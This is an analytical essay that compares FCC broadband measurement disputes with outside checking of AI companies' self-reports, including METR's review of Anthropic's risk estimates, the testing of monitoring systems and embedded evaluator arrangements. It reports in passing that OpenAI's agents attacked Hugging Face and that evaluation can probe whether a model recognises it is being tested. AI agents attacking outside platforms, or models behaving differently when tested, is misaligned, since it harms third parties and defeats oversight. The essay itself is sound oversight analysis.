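Before May 2026, a provider whose data failed a verification or audit had 30 days to file a correction. Under the FCC's *Sixth Report and Order and Fifth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the agency's staff will remove or amend the entry themselves. USTelecom had argued that providers shouldn't have to prepare a new filing when the FCC's system could make the same correction automatically. The change should improve the broadband map because corrections no longer have to wait for the company that made the error. But NTCA, which represents rural providers, objected that if removal from the map is the only consequence of a false claim, companies have less reason to report accurately. The FCC answered that it can still impose penalties, though how well they deter false claims will depend on how often it imposes them.

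The order also ended the requirement to notify providers of Fabric challenges and give them a chance to respond before the FCC prepares the next version of the list. The agency will still publish monthly data on challenges and tell providers which ones it has accepted before the new map appears. It pointed out that of 2,673,550 existing locations that someone had challenged, a different challenger later disputed only 11,759, or about 0.4%. The low rate suggests that most of these decisions were uncontroversial, but it doesn't establish that they were right, because the FCC's system hadn't been alerting providers individually and some may never have noticed the challenges.

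Satellite companies report being able to serve more than 99.7% of locations on the map. But a satellite system might have enough capacity to connect any one house in a county without being able to connect all of them at once. The FCC's rules require these companies to take capacity into account, but the agency rejected a proposal to require supporting data with every filing, reasoning that companies already submit much of it when they apply for licences. Auditors can't check a claim if the provider has discarded the data behind it. In a fact sheet on a draft of the order, the FCC (2026) said it would ask about voluntary best practices for keeping such data.

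### How much the 96.9% figure depends on the filings

The August finding that 96.9% of Americans have access to 100/20 Mbps service excludes satellite service and is based on filings for June 2025. The FCC (2026) counted about 23% fewer people without such service than a year earlier. Even a low error rate in the filings could greatly change that count. If 3% of the people counted as served couldn't get the service, the share without it would be 6.0% instead of 3.1%.

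The consultant who doubts the figure worries more about speed than about missing lines, because providers may file the speed they advertise. The challenge process lets a customer challenge a provider that won't sell the listed speed, but not one whose connection tests slower than promised. FCC staff can lower a filed speed if a verification or audit shows it is unachievable, but they must open an inquiry first.

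This criticism probably matters little for large cable and fiber companies, most of which came close to their advertised speeds in the FCC's last panel. It matters more for small rural wireless providers, which the panel didn't include.

### What outsiders can check in AI self-reports

AI companies publish several kinds of reports about their own products. For most of these reports, outsiders can check only part of the content.

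| Self-report | What an outsider can check | What usually requires inside access |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Scores on public tests, if the tested version is on sale | Results from private tests or unreleased versions |
| Usage study | Whether surveys and donated conversations show similar patterns | The counts of users and messages |
| Incident account | Whether complaints or test scores changed on the stated dates | The technical cause |
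| Change log | Whether it lists a change that outsiders detected | Changes that no outside test detected |
| Risk report | Whether the published evidence supports the conclusions | Whether the company left out contrary evidence |

As in broadband, companies know things that nobody else could report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz says he was at first sceptical of Anthropic's periodic risk reports, which assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The 186-page edition of August 2026 changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to share. His view depends on the company not having silently left out the worst of it, which a reader can't check.

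Companies can also make their self-reports easier to check by recording corrections. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, describes how the company monitors its model Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, Anthropic added a note that its staff had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system to look for weaknesses, not the whole system. The dated log lets readers find this correction, which makes a substantial difference to anyone relying on the monitoring.

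### The "Silent Updates" study

A system card is useful to a customer only if it describes the model the customer is using. In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders could confirm that it does, using public documents and ordinary paid access. They scored nine developers that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts, including Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure and Together AI.

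The scorecard had 29 questions for developers, covering version names, change logs, how the chatbot relates to the endpoint, the retirement of old models, safety tests, repeatable settings, and support for outside monitoring. Four more questions applied only to hosts. One researcher did all the scoring and saved a link, a date and a quotation for each score, more than 270 pieces of evidence in all. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores. For questions on which every company scored zero, the researchers searched for a counterexample.

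The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37, or 44%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere scored 22, but it has no comparable consumer chatbot, so two questions didn't apply and it actually earned a slightly larger share of its available points than OpenAI. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals:

| What the developer does | Developers |
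|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public change log | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a fixed version that customers can select | 5 of 9 |
| Describes changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 of 9 |
| Flags changes relevant to safety in its log | 2 of 9 |
| Lists which fixed version each general name currently points to | 2 of 9 |
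| Names the exact version it tested for safety | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders match a reply to the safety test of the model that produced it | 0 of 9 |
| States which exact version its chatbot uses | 0 of 7 |

Companies published many safety results, but outsiders couldn't reliably match them to the products on sale. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking". Customers could select a version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't specify which dated version produced the results. Anthropic came closest to providing this match. It reported that it had tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, though some of its figures for dangerous abilities were the highest scores among several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

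Six of the seven hosts earned three points out of four, and Fireworks earned two. Together AI was the only one to disclose how far it had compressed each model. Hosts may keep selling a model version after its developer has withdrawn it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own endpoint on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

Better identification is possible. The host Replicate gives each version a content hash, a code calculated from the files that changes if the files change. A tester can record the hash and request the same version later. The customer still has to trust that Replicate is running the files the hash identifies, but an undisclosed substitution would contradict a specific public statement.

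The study measures what companies disclose rather than what they do, so a low score isn't evidence that a company changed its models secretly. Similarly, a zero for matching replies to safety tests means only that the researchers found no public way to match them. No second person scored the companies independently. Meta's service was open only to selected users for part of the study, which limited what the researchers could check. The total score also depends on debatable weights. Most questions are worth one point, but numerical ones, such as how many days' notice a company gives before retiring a model, can be worth up to three.

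Abraham and Bucknall propose that a company's duties should depend on how its system changes. A large change in ability or in how often a model refuses would require new safety tests. A smaller measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation. If the company changed a hidden instruction, filter or routing rule, it would have to log the change within a fixed period. The log would provide information that tests can't, because an outsider may detect different answers without learning which component changed. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that companies could tune their systems to keep results steady on the official questions while behaviour changed elsewhere.

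### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

A careful reader can find a gap in a system card, but may have no way to know that a company's private estimate is less certain than its public one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The company's safety policy has a threshold at that factor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects its models' abilities improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, but didn't take part in METR's review of Anthropic.

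METR read a private version of the report. The commentator Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

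Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, so the company didn't publish a number it knew to be false. But the statement left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was about whether it had crossed that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

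METR had unusually broad access from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a list of what it was given besides the private report: data on training and computing power, test scores for internal models, the company's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and interviews with staff. METR didn't try the unreleased models itself.

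METR could see from the private report alone how close Anthropic's estimate was to a factor of two, but it needed the scores of unreleased models to make its own estimate of the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, whereas the internal models make a lasting acceleration look more likely. Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. Because this estimate is for October, it can't settle whether Anthropic had passed a factor of two in July.

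Reviewers with less access can still find weak reasoning. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February 2026 report, the evaluators doubted Anthropic's use of a staff survey because their own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. They also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal August report alone for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight.

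The public can't repeat METR's full analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, since METR had no product to defend, but it is a weaker check than the broadband lookups, which anyone could repeat.

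### A procedure for checking one claim

A checker has to decide what a company is claiming and restate it as a testable quantity. "AI makes our research faster" could mean that employees finish their own tasks sooner or that the company's models improve faster. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, while METR estimated that models were improving at about twice the old rate.

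Suppose a company advertises that at least 95% of the citations in its search assistant's answers are accurate. A team could restate this as "In English answers on the free website in March, the linked page supports the cited sentence at least 95% of the time." The team should ask the company to comment on this definition before testing begins, so that it doesn't have to make a late exception, as the FCC did for Cox.

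The team asks 800 questions drawn from donated conversations and picks one cited sentence at random from each answer. It saves the answer and the linked page, because the page might change later. Two reviewers judge each case and find that the page fails to support the sentence in 72 of them. User complaints would have been easier to collect, but like challenges to the FCC's map, they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

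The provider should be able to contest errors. It gets the evidence for all 72 apparent errors and has 30 days to reply. It contests 30, and a third reviewer who hasn't seen the earlier verdicts agrees with the provider about 12, which leaves 60 errors.

The company has no reason to point out errors that the reviewers missed, so this step can only lower the rate. To correct for this, the third reviewer also checks a random 200 of the 728 citations that passed and finds 4 errors, or 2%. If that rate holds for all 728, the reviewers missed about 15 errors.

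| Stage | Errors | Share of 800 citations |
|---|---|---|
| After the first two reviewers | 72 | 9.0% |
| After the company's challenges | 60 | 7.5% |
| With the estimate of missed errors | About 75 | 9.3% |

The true error rate is very probably above the advertised maximum of 5%, because even the figure most favourable to the company is 7.5%, with a sampling error of about 1.8 percentage points either way. If the team had found 46 errors instead of 60, the rate would have been 5.75% and the team couldn't have ruled out 5%. The estimate of missed errors is less certain because it is based on only four cases, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 37. The team should publish all three rates, the saved cases and the company's replies.

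This method doesn't work for a claim such as Anthropic's factor of two, because there is no list of cases to sample. The closest equivalent is to recalculate the figure under every reasonable assumption and publish the range. When METR varied its assumption about how hard the test questions were, the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

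## Getting access, data and the right to publish

METR could check Anthropic's estimate only because the company shared private data, and Anthropic then decided how much of that data readers could see. Similarly, the FCC needed broadband providers' help to run its panel, so it agreed to limits on what outsiders could learn from the results.

### What cooperation bought the FCC, and what it cost

Providers confirmed plans and found recruits. They could also tell the FCC's contractor in confidence how many subscribers each plan had, which helped because the FCC took months to analyse the counts on Form 477. In return, a provider could use its results from the programme to meet FCC disclosure rules. Burger and colleagues find it hard to imagine such a programme lasting a decade without a regulator's involvement or some cooperation from providers.

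Each plan's weight in a provider's average depended on its subscriber count, which the FCC kept confidential. Suppose a provider sells three plans, whose customers get 104%, 96% and 82% of the advertised speed. Its average is 98.6% if 50%, 40% and 10% of its customers have these plans, but 89.2% if the shares are 20%, 20% and 60%. Someone who has all the raw measurements but not the shares can tell only that the average is between 82% and 104%. The FCC could have published each share rounded to the nearest 10%. In this example, that would have let outsiders calculate the average to within about one percentage point, while revealing less to competitors than the exact counts would.

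From 2013 the FCC let American academics run their own experiments on the panel's devices, but some were frustrated that they couldn't freely name the providers in their findings. Burger and colleagues attribute these limits to federal law, not to the programme, and say that researchers could make separate agreements with the providers. But a researcher who had found a fault might then need permission from the company responsible for it.

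A programme could avoid some of this dependence by asking volunteers for a copy of their bill instead of asking the provider to confirm their plan. This would take more staff time and might deter some volunteers, but the provider would no longer need a list of testers.

### Why M-Lab stopped hosting the FCC's tests

M-Lab had hosted the server side of SamKnows' tests since 2009. In a letter to the FCC, Measurement Lab (2020) gives a timeline of how the arrangement ended. M-Lab had required open-source code since 2008, but its old servers didn't enforce the rule. In January 2018, M-Lab published plans for new servers that would run only open-source software and began discussing the details with SamKnows.

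SamKnows raised no technical objection that year, according to M-Lab. In February 2019 its management opposed opening the code, calling it a threat to the company's business model. SamKnows missed a March deadline for supplying the software, then spent the summer on a legal review of M-Lab's new agreement. M-Lab delayed upgrading its American servers until November so that the FCC could finish its 2019 tests. On 14 February 2020 SamKnows told M-Lab that it wouldn't provide an open-source server, so M-Lab couldn't host the next round.

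This is one side's account. Burger and colleagues don't discuss the split, but they confirm that the test code had once been public but no longer was, and that the FCC's servers had moved to a commercial cloud host. SamKnows had an understandable reason to refuse, since it sold its measurements to other customers and a rival could have copied an open test. But the FCC was paying for these tests with public money and, as M-Lab pointed out, had committed itself to open code. The FCC was in a better position than M-Lab to insist on this, for example by making it a condition of the contract.

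The move also made earlier and later results harder to compare, because a change in measured speed could come from the new servers. M-Lab asked the FCC to tell participants and update its public description of the method. A programme that has to change servers should run tests to both the old and new servers for a few weeks to measure the difference.

### What each level of access can answer

AI evaluators also have to negotiate over access, and how much they need depends on the question they want to answer. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe one system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues treat the first level as the best of current practice, recommend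 the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider the top two not yet feasible.

The table separates the kinds of access that such audits can combine.

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often does the chatbot refuse medical questions? | Did the model or a filter cause the refusal? |
| Partial view of internals, such as hidden instructions, raw reasoning and token probabilities | Did the model write that it thought it was being tested? | Did it recognise the test without writing so? |
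| Full internals, including weights and copies saved during training | When in training did a behaviour appear? | Did the company know about it? |
| Documents and staff | Which tests did the company run but not publish? | Does the product behave as the documents describe? |

An evaluator may have one kind of access but lack another. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff but didn't try the unreleased models. Conversely, anyone can download an open-weight model without learning anything about the developer's decisions.

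Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need more access than the ability to query a model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that testing the finished model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on whether a company monitors every internal use of a model, which an evaluator can't learn by questioning the model. Apollo stands to gain from wider access, but its argument is sound for risks inside a company. The argument doesn't apply to the refusal rate of a public chatbot, which a team can measure with ordinary accounts.

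### Testing without the company's permission

A company can close those accounts. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms forbade users from extracting answers automatically or getting around rate limits, which restrict how many requests an account can send in a given period. Typing the 3,840 questions from the earlier schedule by hand would take 128 hours at two minutes each. Developer endpoints allow automation, but they are a different product from the consumer service.

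Some testers have lost their accounts. In late 2023, the artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of film frames. Midjourney banned Southen without refunding the subscription, then did so again after Southen opened a new account and reported more results. Bans can also bias a measurement. If a company closes accounts used to ask about overdoses, a larger share of the answers collected will be to less sensitive questions, and the refusal rate will look too low. The team should therefore publish how many accounts it lost and which questions went unanswered.

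In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue or ban people who test their AI systems in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Since a company can't easily tell a researcher from someone seeking dangerous advice, universities or other independent bodies could decide who qualifies for protection, or researchers could appeal against a ban.

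A researcher who registers with the company gives up the anonymity that protects a test from special treatment. An independent body could solve this by holding the list of test accounts and revealing it only after the test or if the company closes one of them. Similarly, in the FCC's panel, SamKnows knew the volunteers' addresses but the FCC didn't.

In 2025, Longpre and many of the same researchers proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security holes, and a central body to pass on reports of flaws that affect several companies' models.

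Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. In response to a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, although the scope remained unclear. Cohere's terms allowed deliberate stress-testing. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, updated in November 2025, invites people acting in good faith to report security flaws, but a high refusal rate wouldn't qualify as one.

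The broadest commitment is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Its safety chapter commits developers of the most capable models not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, and normally not to delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. But the code is voluntary, concerns large-scale risks, and lets companies set criteria for accepting evaluators, so a team that opens 120 accounts to measure medical refusals can't count on its protection. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still urging policymakers and developers to create safe harbours for auditors who follow established practices.

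### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 both companies promised deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says a METR team had begun to get "employee-like access" by 15 October. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions.

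OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week study and says that Transluce's access isn't "employee-like". The table compares three of the arrangements. The redaction and disclosure terms it lists for METR come from METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

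| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts, and safety documents |
| Redaction | Anthropic may redact any non-public information | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
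| Other limits on publication | No veto for Anthropic | No findings based on employees' remarks, unless OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

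OpenAI has more control over what its assessors can investigate. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. These points are reasonable for a pilot, but the assessors still don't have the kind of access an employee has.

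The ban on publishing results about internal models works as a veto on that subject. Transluce will study at least one such model, but the public won't see the findings, even though Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise from internal use. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee, so the final decision stays within OpenAI's governance.

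OpenAI can also ask for delays. Its principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company's own tests are weak, because readers may be relying on those tests in the meantime.

The terms for METR and Goodfire at OpenAI differ again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan to let METR examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Under the plan, METR would set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire plans to publish what it learns, but its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks makes its role look like contract work.

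A right to redact can have very different effects. In an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic's redactions in the November assessment went much further, but METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without the right to disclose redactions, METR couldn't have warned readers how much weaker the published evidence was in the November assessment.

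Anthropic argues that some evidence could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. Brundage and colleagues compare this to financial auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) answers that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and no standard safety claims that an auditor could simply verify. A reader of a company's audited accounts knows roughly what the auditor had to check, but two competent AI evaluators could examine different evidence and reach different verdicts. Until such standards exist, readers need to see more of the evidence, even if they trust the evaluator.

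### Whether European law can compel access

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to get data without relying on the company's goodwill. This access covers online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for non-public data about risks such as harm to public health, elections or children. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge.

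The company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would create serious security or confidentiality problems, but the regulator decides. The Act also entitles qualifying researchers to data that is already public on a platform, even if the company's terms forbid collecting it. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

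The Act covers AI services only in part. An AI feature can come under it through the platform that contains it. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the chatbot Grok to its platform. A standalone chatbot must itself qualify as a platform or search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. But the duty to share data starts only after the Commission designates a service, and designating the search feature might not cover answers that ChatGPT gives without searching. An endpoint sold to businesses is even less likely to qualify.

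### Publishing data without exposing users

A team that gets data still has to protect the people in it. The FCC's devices recorded speeds, not the websites people visited, but the timing of tests could reveal when someone was using the connection. The FCC therefore published each panelist's location only as a census block, or as the larger census tract if fewer than 1,000 people lived in the block.

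Measurement Lab's *Notice of Oral Ex Parte Communications* (2013) describes how the programme kept performance results separate from personal details. M-Lab's servers collected the results, which became public in raw form, while volunteers and providers gave personal details to SamKnows. M-Lab recommended the same separation for the FCC's mobile tests, which would otherwise have stored each phone's location and device number with its speed results.

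Publishing the raw data works well for scripted AI tests. The team can release every prompt, answer, time and setting, and replace account names with random codes. If it wants to reuse the prompts, it can delay their release.

In donated conversations, the measurement is much harder to separate from personal information because the text is both. A relative might recognise who wrote a message about a rare illness even without a name. The team should keep the conversations on a secure system where approved researchers can check its work, and publish only labels such as the topic and whether the chatbot refused.

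Labels can also identify people if they are too detailed. Suppose a team publishes the state, day and topic of 5,000 conversations from four weeks. With 50 states, 28 days and 20 topics, there are 28,000 combinations. If the conversations are spread evenly at random, about 84% of them will have a unique combination. Someone who knows that a neighbour in Vermont asked about a particular illness on a particular day could find out whether the chatbot refused. If the team instead publishes four regions, one date range and the same topics, there are only 80 combinations, with an average of about 62 conversations in each. It should still withhold any combination with only a few donors, because one person may have contributed all the conversations in it.

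### Terms to settle in writing before work starts

Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A written agreement should settle at least the following points. The time limits are suggestions, except for the 30-business-day limit, which matches the European code.

| Subject | What to agree |
|---|---|
| Scope | The product, version and measures, with rules for excluding results that both sides fix before seeing any |
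| Access | The systems, records and employees available; the company answers further requests within five business days |
| Redaction | A short list of permitted grounds; the company gives a reason for each cut, and someone outside the company settles disputes |
| Delay | At most 30 business days to fix a dangerous flaw, after which the evaluator may publish without approval |
| Disclosure | The evaluator may report every refusal of access, every redaction and their effect on the findings |
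| Money | Who pays for staff and computing; payment doesn't depend on the findings, and evaluators hold no shares in the company |
| Data and code | Who keeps each kind of data, when they delete it, and whether the test code stays open for the whole series |
| Departure | Either side may leave, but the evaluator keeps the right to publish results it has already collected |

A small team may not get all of these terms. It can still produce a useful study with narrower access if it keeps the right to publish its findings and disclose the limits. If the company insists on approving the report, the team would do better to use ordinary accounts and study a smaller question.

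## Who runs the measurement and what weight its results carry

An agreement can settle what a measurer may publish, but people may still distrust the results because of who owns or pays for the test equipment. In July 2012, M-Lab's supporters, the FCC and the broadband providers argued publicly about who should run the servers for the official tests.

### The 2012 dispute over servers

The dispute followed two faults in the data. The FCC had planned to base its second report on tests from March 2012, but tests to certain M-Lab servers gradually slowed that month and lost more packets, whichever provider the household used. The FCC's *2012 Measuring Broadband America July Report Technical Appendix* (2012) explains that much of the test period had passed before the problem was fixed. The FCC, SamKnows and the participating providers therefore decided to use April's data instead. Then one server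 site's internet link failed for six days in April. The same parties dropped those six days for every site, "in the interest of fairness", and used the other 24.

The appendix credits these decisions to parties other than M-Lab. Although M-Lab existed to make such data public, it had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the March results early and analyse the fault.

The test servers that some providers ran inside their own networks can help locate such a fault. Suppose customers of several providers average 20 Mbps both to their own provider's server and to an M-Lab server outside. If the M-Lab results fall to 15 Mbps for every provider while the inside results stay at 20, the M-Lab server or its connection is probably at fault. If the M-Lab results fall for only one provider's customers, the more likely cause is that provider's links to other networks.

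On 15 July Vint Cerf of Google asked researchers to sign a letter to the FCC. In *Urgent M-LAB issue at FCC* (2012), he warned that the programme was proposing to replace M-Lab with "only ISP-managed servers", apparently at the telecom companies' bidding. Meredith Whittaker, also at Google, managed the campaign. The letter argued that outsiders couldn't properly confirm or repeat results from a closed system run by the companies being tested. It suggested that anyone wanting to add servers should contribute them to M-Lab, which would run them all by the same published rules.

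David Young of Verizon said Cerf's claim was false. Techdirt's *Telcos Deny Trying To Turn FCC's Open Network Diagnostics Into A Closed* quotes his reply that providers had made no such request and that the FCC would keep using M-Lab's data, though it might also rely on the providers' servers. Young added that SamKnows had found both of that spring's faults by using the providers' servers as a reference, and that M-Lab hadn't noticed the first one itself. Henning Schulzrinne, then the FCC's chief technology officer, also called the claim false and said that any new servers would only make the system more resilient.

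On 20 July Sascha Meinrath, a co-founder of M-Lab, released the proposal. According to NNSquad's *The FCC Internet Measurement Controversy Heats Up*, it described a way to use results from servers inside the providers' networks "as our primary data source for reports" in the future. Techdirt's *Here's The Proposal The FCC Says Doesn't Exist To Move Network Diagnostics* points out that the proposal also allowed another server to replace M-Lab. But a reader who had studied the document noted in the comments that outside servers would remain as a check, and that the programme could discard a provider's own results if they were wrong. SamKnows also wanted administrator access to the providers' servers to investigate bad data.

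Cerf was therefore wrong that only the providers' servers would remain. Schulzrinne's first denial was also misleading, because a server added as a backup could later have become the main source. In a second statement, on 18 July, he acknowledged that the FCC was reviewing a proposal to add provider servers but said the agency hadn't acted on it.

The providers had a good technical argument, because the FCC wanted to measure the access network, and a server inside that network does so without interference from anyone else's equipment. But the provider would have decided where to put the server and how well to maintain it. A household whose film arrived at 8 Mbps through a congested interconnection would also have appeared in the official results as getting 100 Mbps.

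The providers' servers never became the main source. Burger and colleagues confirm that the FCC's reports still used only outside servers in 2023. M-Lab did lose its role in the programme, but that was because SamKnows refused in 2020 to meet M-Lab's open-source rules, as Measurement Lab's *Recent updates regarding the SamKnows experiment* explains.

### The monthly meetings

The FCC had discussed the extra servers in its Measurement Collaborative, a monthly meeting about the programme. Providers, academics, public-interest groups and equipment makers attended, and members of the public could also attend. The FCC posted the minutes and other materials in its public filing system. Burger and colleagues know of no other network measurement programme with this much contact between the parties.

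The best argument for involving the providers is that the FCC needed them to confirm each household's broadband plan. Without that help, it might have compared measured speeds with the wrong advertised speed for about 1,150 of the 8,011 households sending data in April 2012. The providers' statisticians also reviewed and agreed to the sampling plan, which made it harder for a company to blame the sample for a bad result.

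The meetings also improved the tests. Bauer and colleagues suggested splitting each speed test into short intervals to show how much of the result came from the cable companies' temporary bursts of speed. The FCC did this until the bursts became rare. When providers asked how to test connections of a gigabit or more, the FCC set up a technical group to work on the question.

The programme also lasted much longer than most academic measurement projects, which tend to end when a grant runs out or a key researcher leaves. Burger and colleagues say this is partly because the industry cooperated. They know the programme well, but all three have worked at the FCC, so they aren't neutral judges of its success.

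The case against this arrangement is that the companies could influence the results after seeing them. The 2012 exclusions set a precedent for letting the companies under test help decide which days counted, although those exclusions were reasonable, because neither fault was in a provider's network and both affected all the providers. Later exclusions, such as the removal of Cox's low score from the main charts, favoured a single company.

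Researchers who wanted to run experiments on the FCC's devices also had to present those experiments to the Collaborative first. Other experts could then catch mistakes, but the providers learned what the researchers planned to measure. Large companies could probably spare engineers for monthly meetings for ten years more easily than a small public-interest group could.

The FCC could have kept most of the benefits by letting providers comment on the methods and supply evidence of faults, while having people with no stake in the scores decide which data to exclude. A company might have left the programme over such a rule, as some large providers had left over the reports.

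### Who paid for the measurements

Google, which supported M-Lab with staff and computing, had a financial interest in the 2012 dispute because it owned YouTube. Lauren Weinstein, who runs NNSquad, recalls helping to organise the meeting at Google that led to M-Lab.

M-Lab's open data makes it hard for a funder to falsify a result without being caught, but a funder can still influence which questions the project investigates. M-Lab put its servers where they could reveal congestion between networks, which content companies had reason to publicise. Later upgrades to the links confirmed that the congestion was real, and access providers had just as much reason to prefer tests that couldn't detect it. Cerf suggested that providers donate servers to M-Lab, which would have transferred control of the equipment from the providers to a project that depended on another interested company.

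The FCC paid SamKnows to test the providers, and some providers paid it for their own measurements. SamKnows therefore had more to lose from angering the industry than a contractor that worked only for the regulator, though this doesn't prove that it favoured the providers.

Public funding avoided this conflict but was less dependable. Burger and colleagues say the FCC's budget limited the number of devices, and that other priorities at the agency competed for the money. They suggest building tests into ordinary home routers, which would be much cheaper than mailing out separate devices. But providers had to install the router software that SamKnows offered, so the FCC would have become more dependent on the companies it was measuring.

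### Whether the FCC programme still runs

The FCC's in-home tests have stopped. Hawaii's Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs told participants that the FCC ended its partnership with SamKnows on 1 August 2023, and directed them to instructions for stopping any further data collection by the company. RCR Wireless reports that funding was cut and the programme is no longer active.

The thirteenth report can give the opposite impression. The FCC published it in August 2024, a year after the partnership ended, and called the programme "an ongoing nationwide study", but the data were from 2022. The FCC also applied to extend its authorisation to collect broadband test data, which left it free to test again but isn't evidence that it did.

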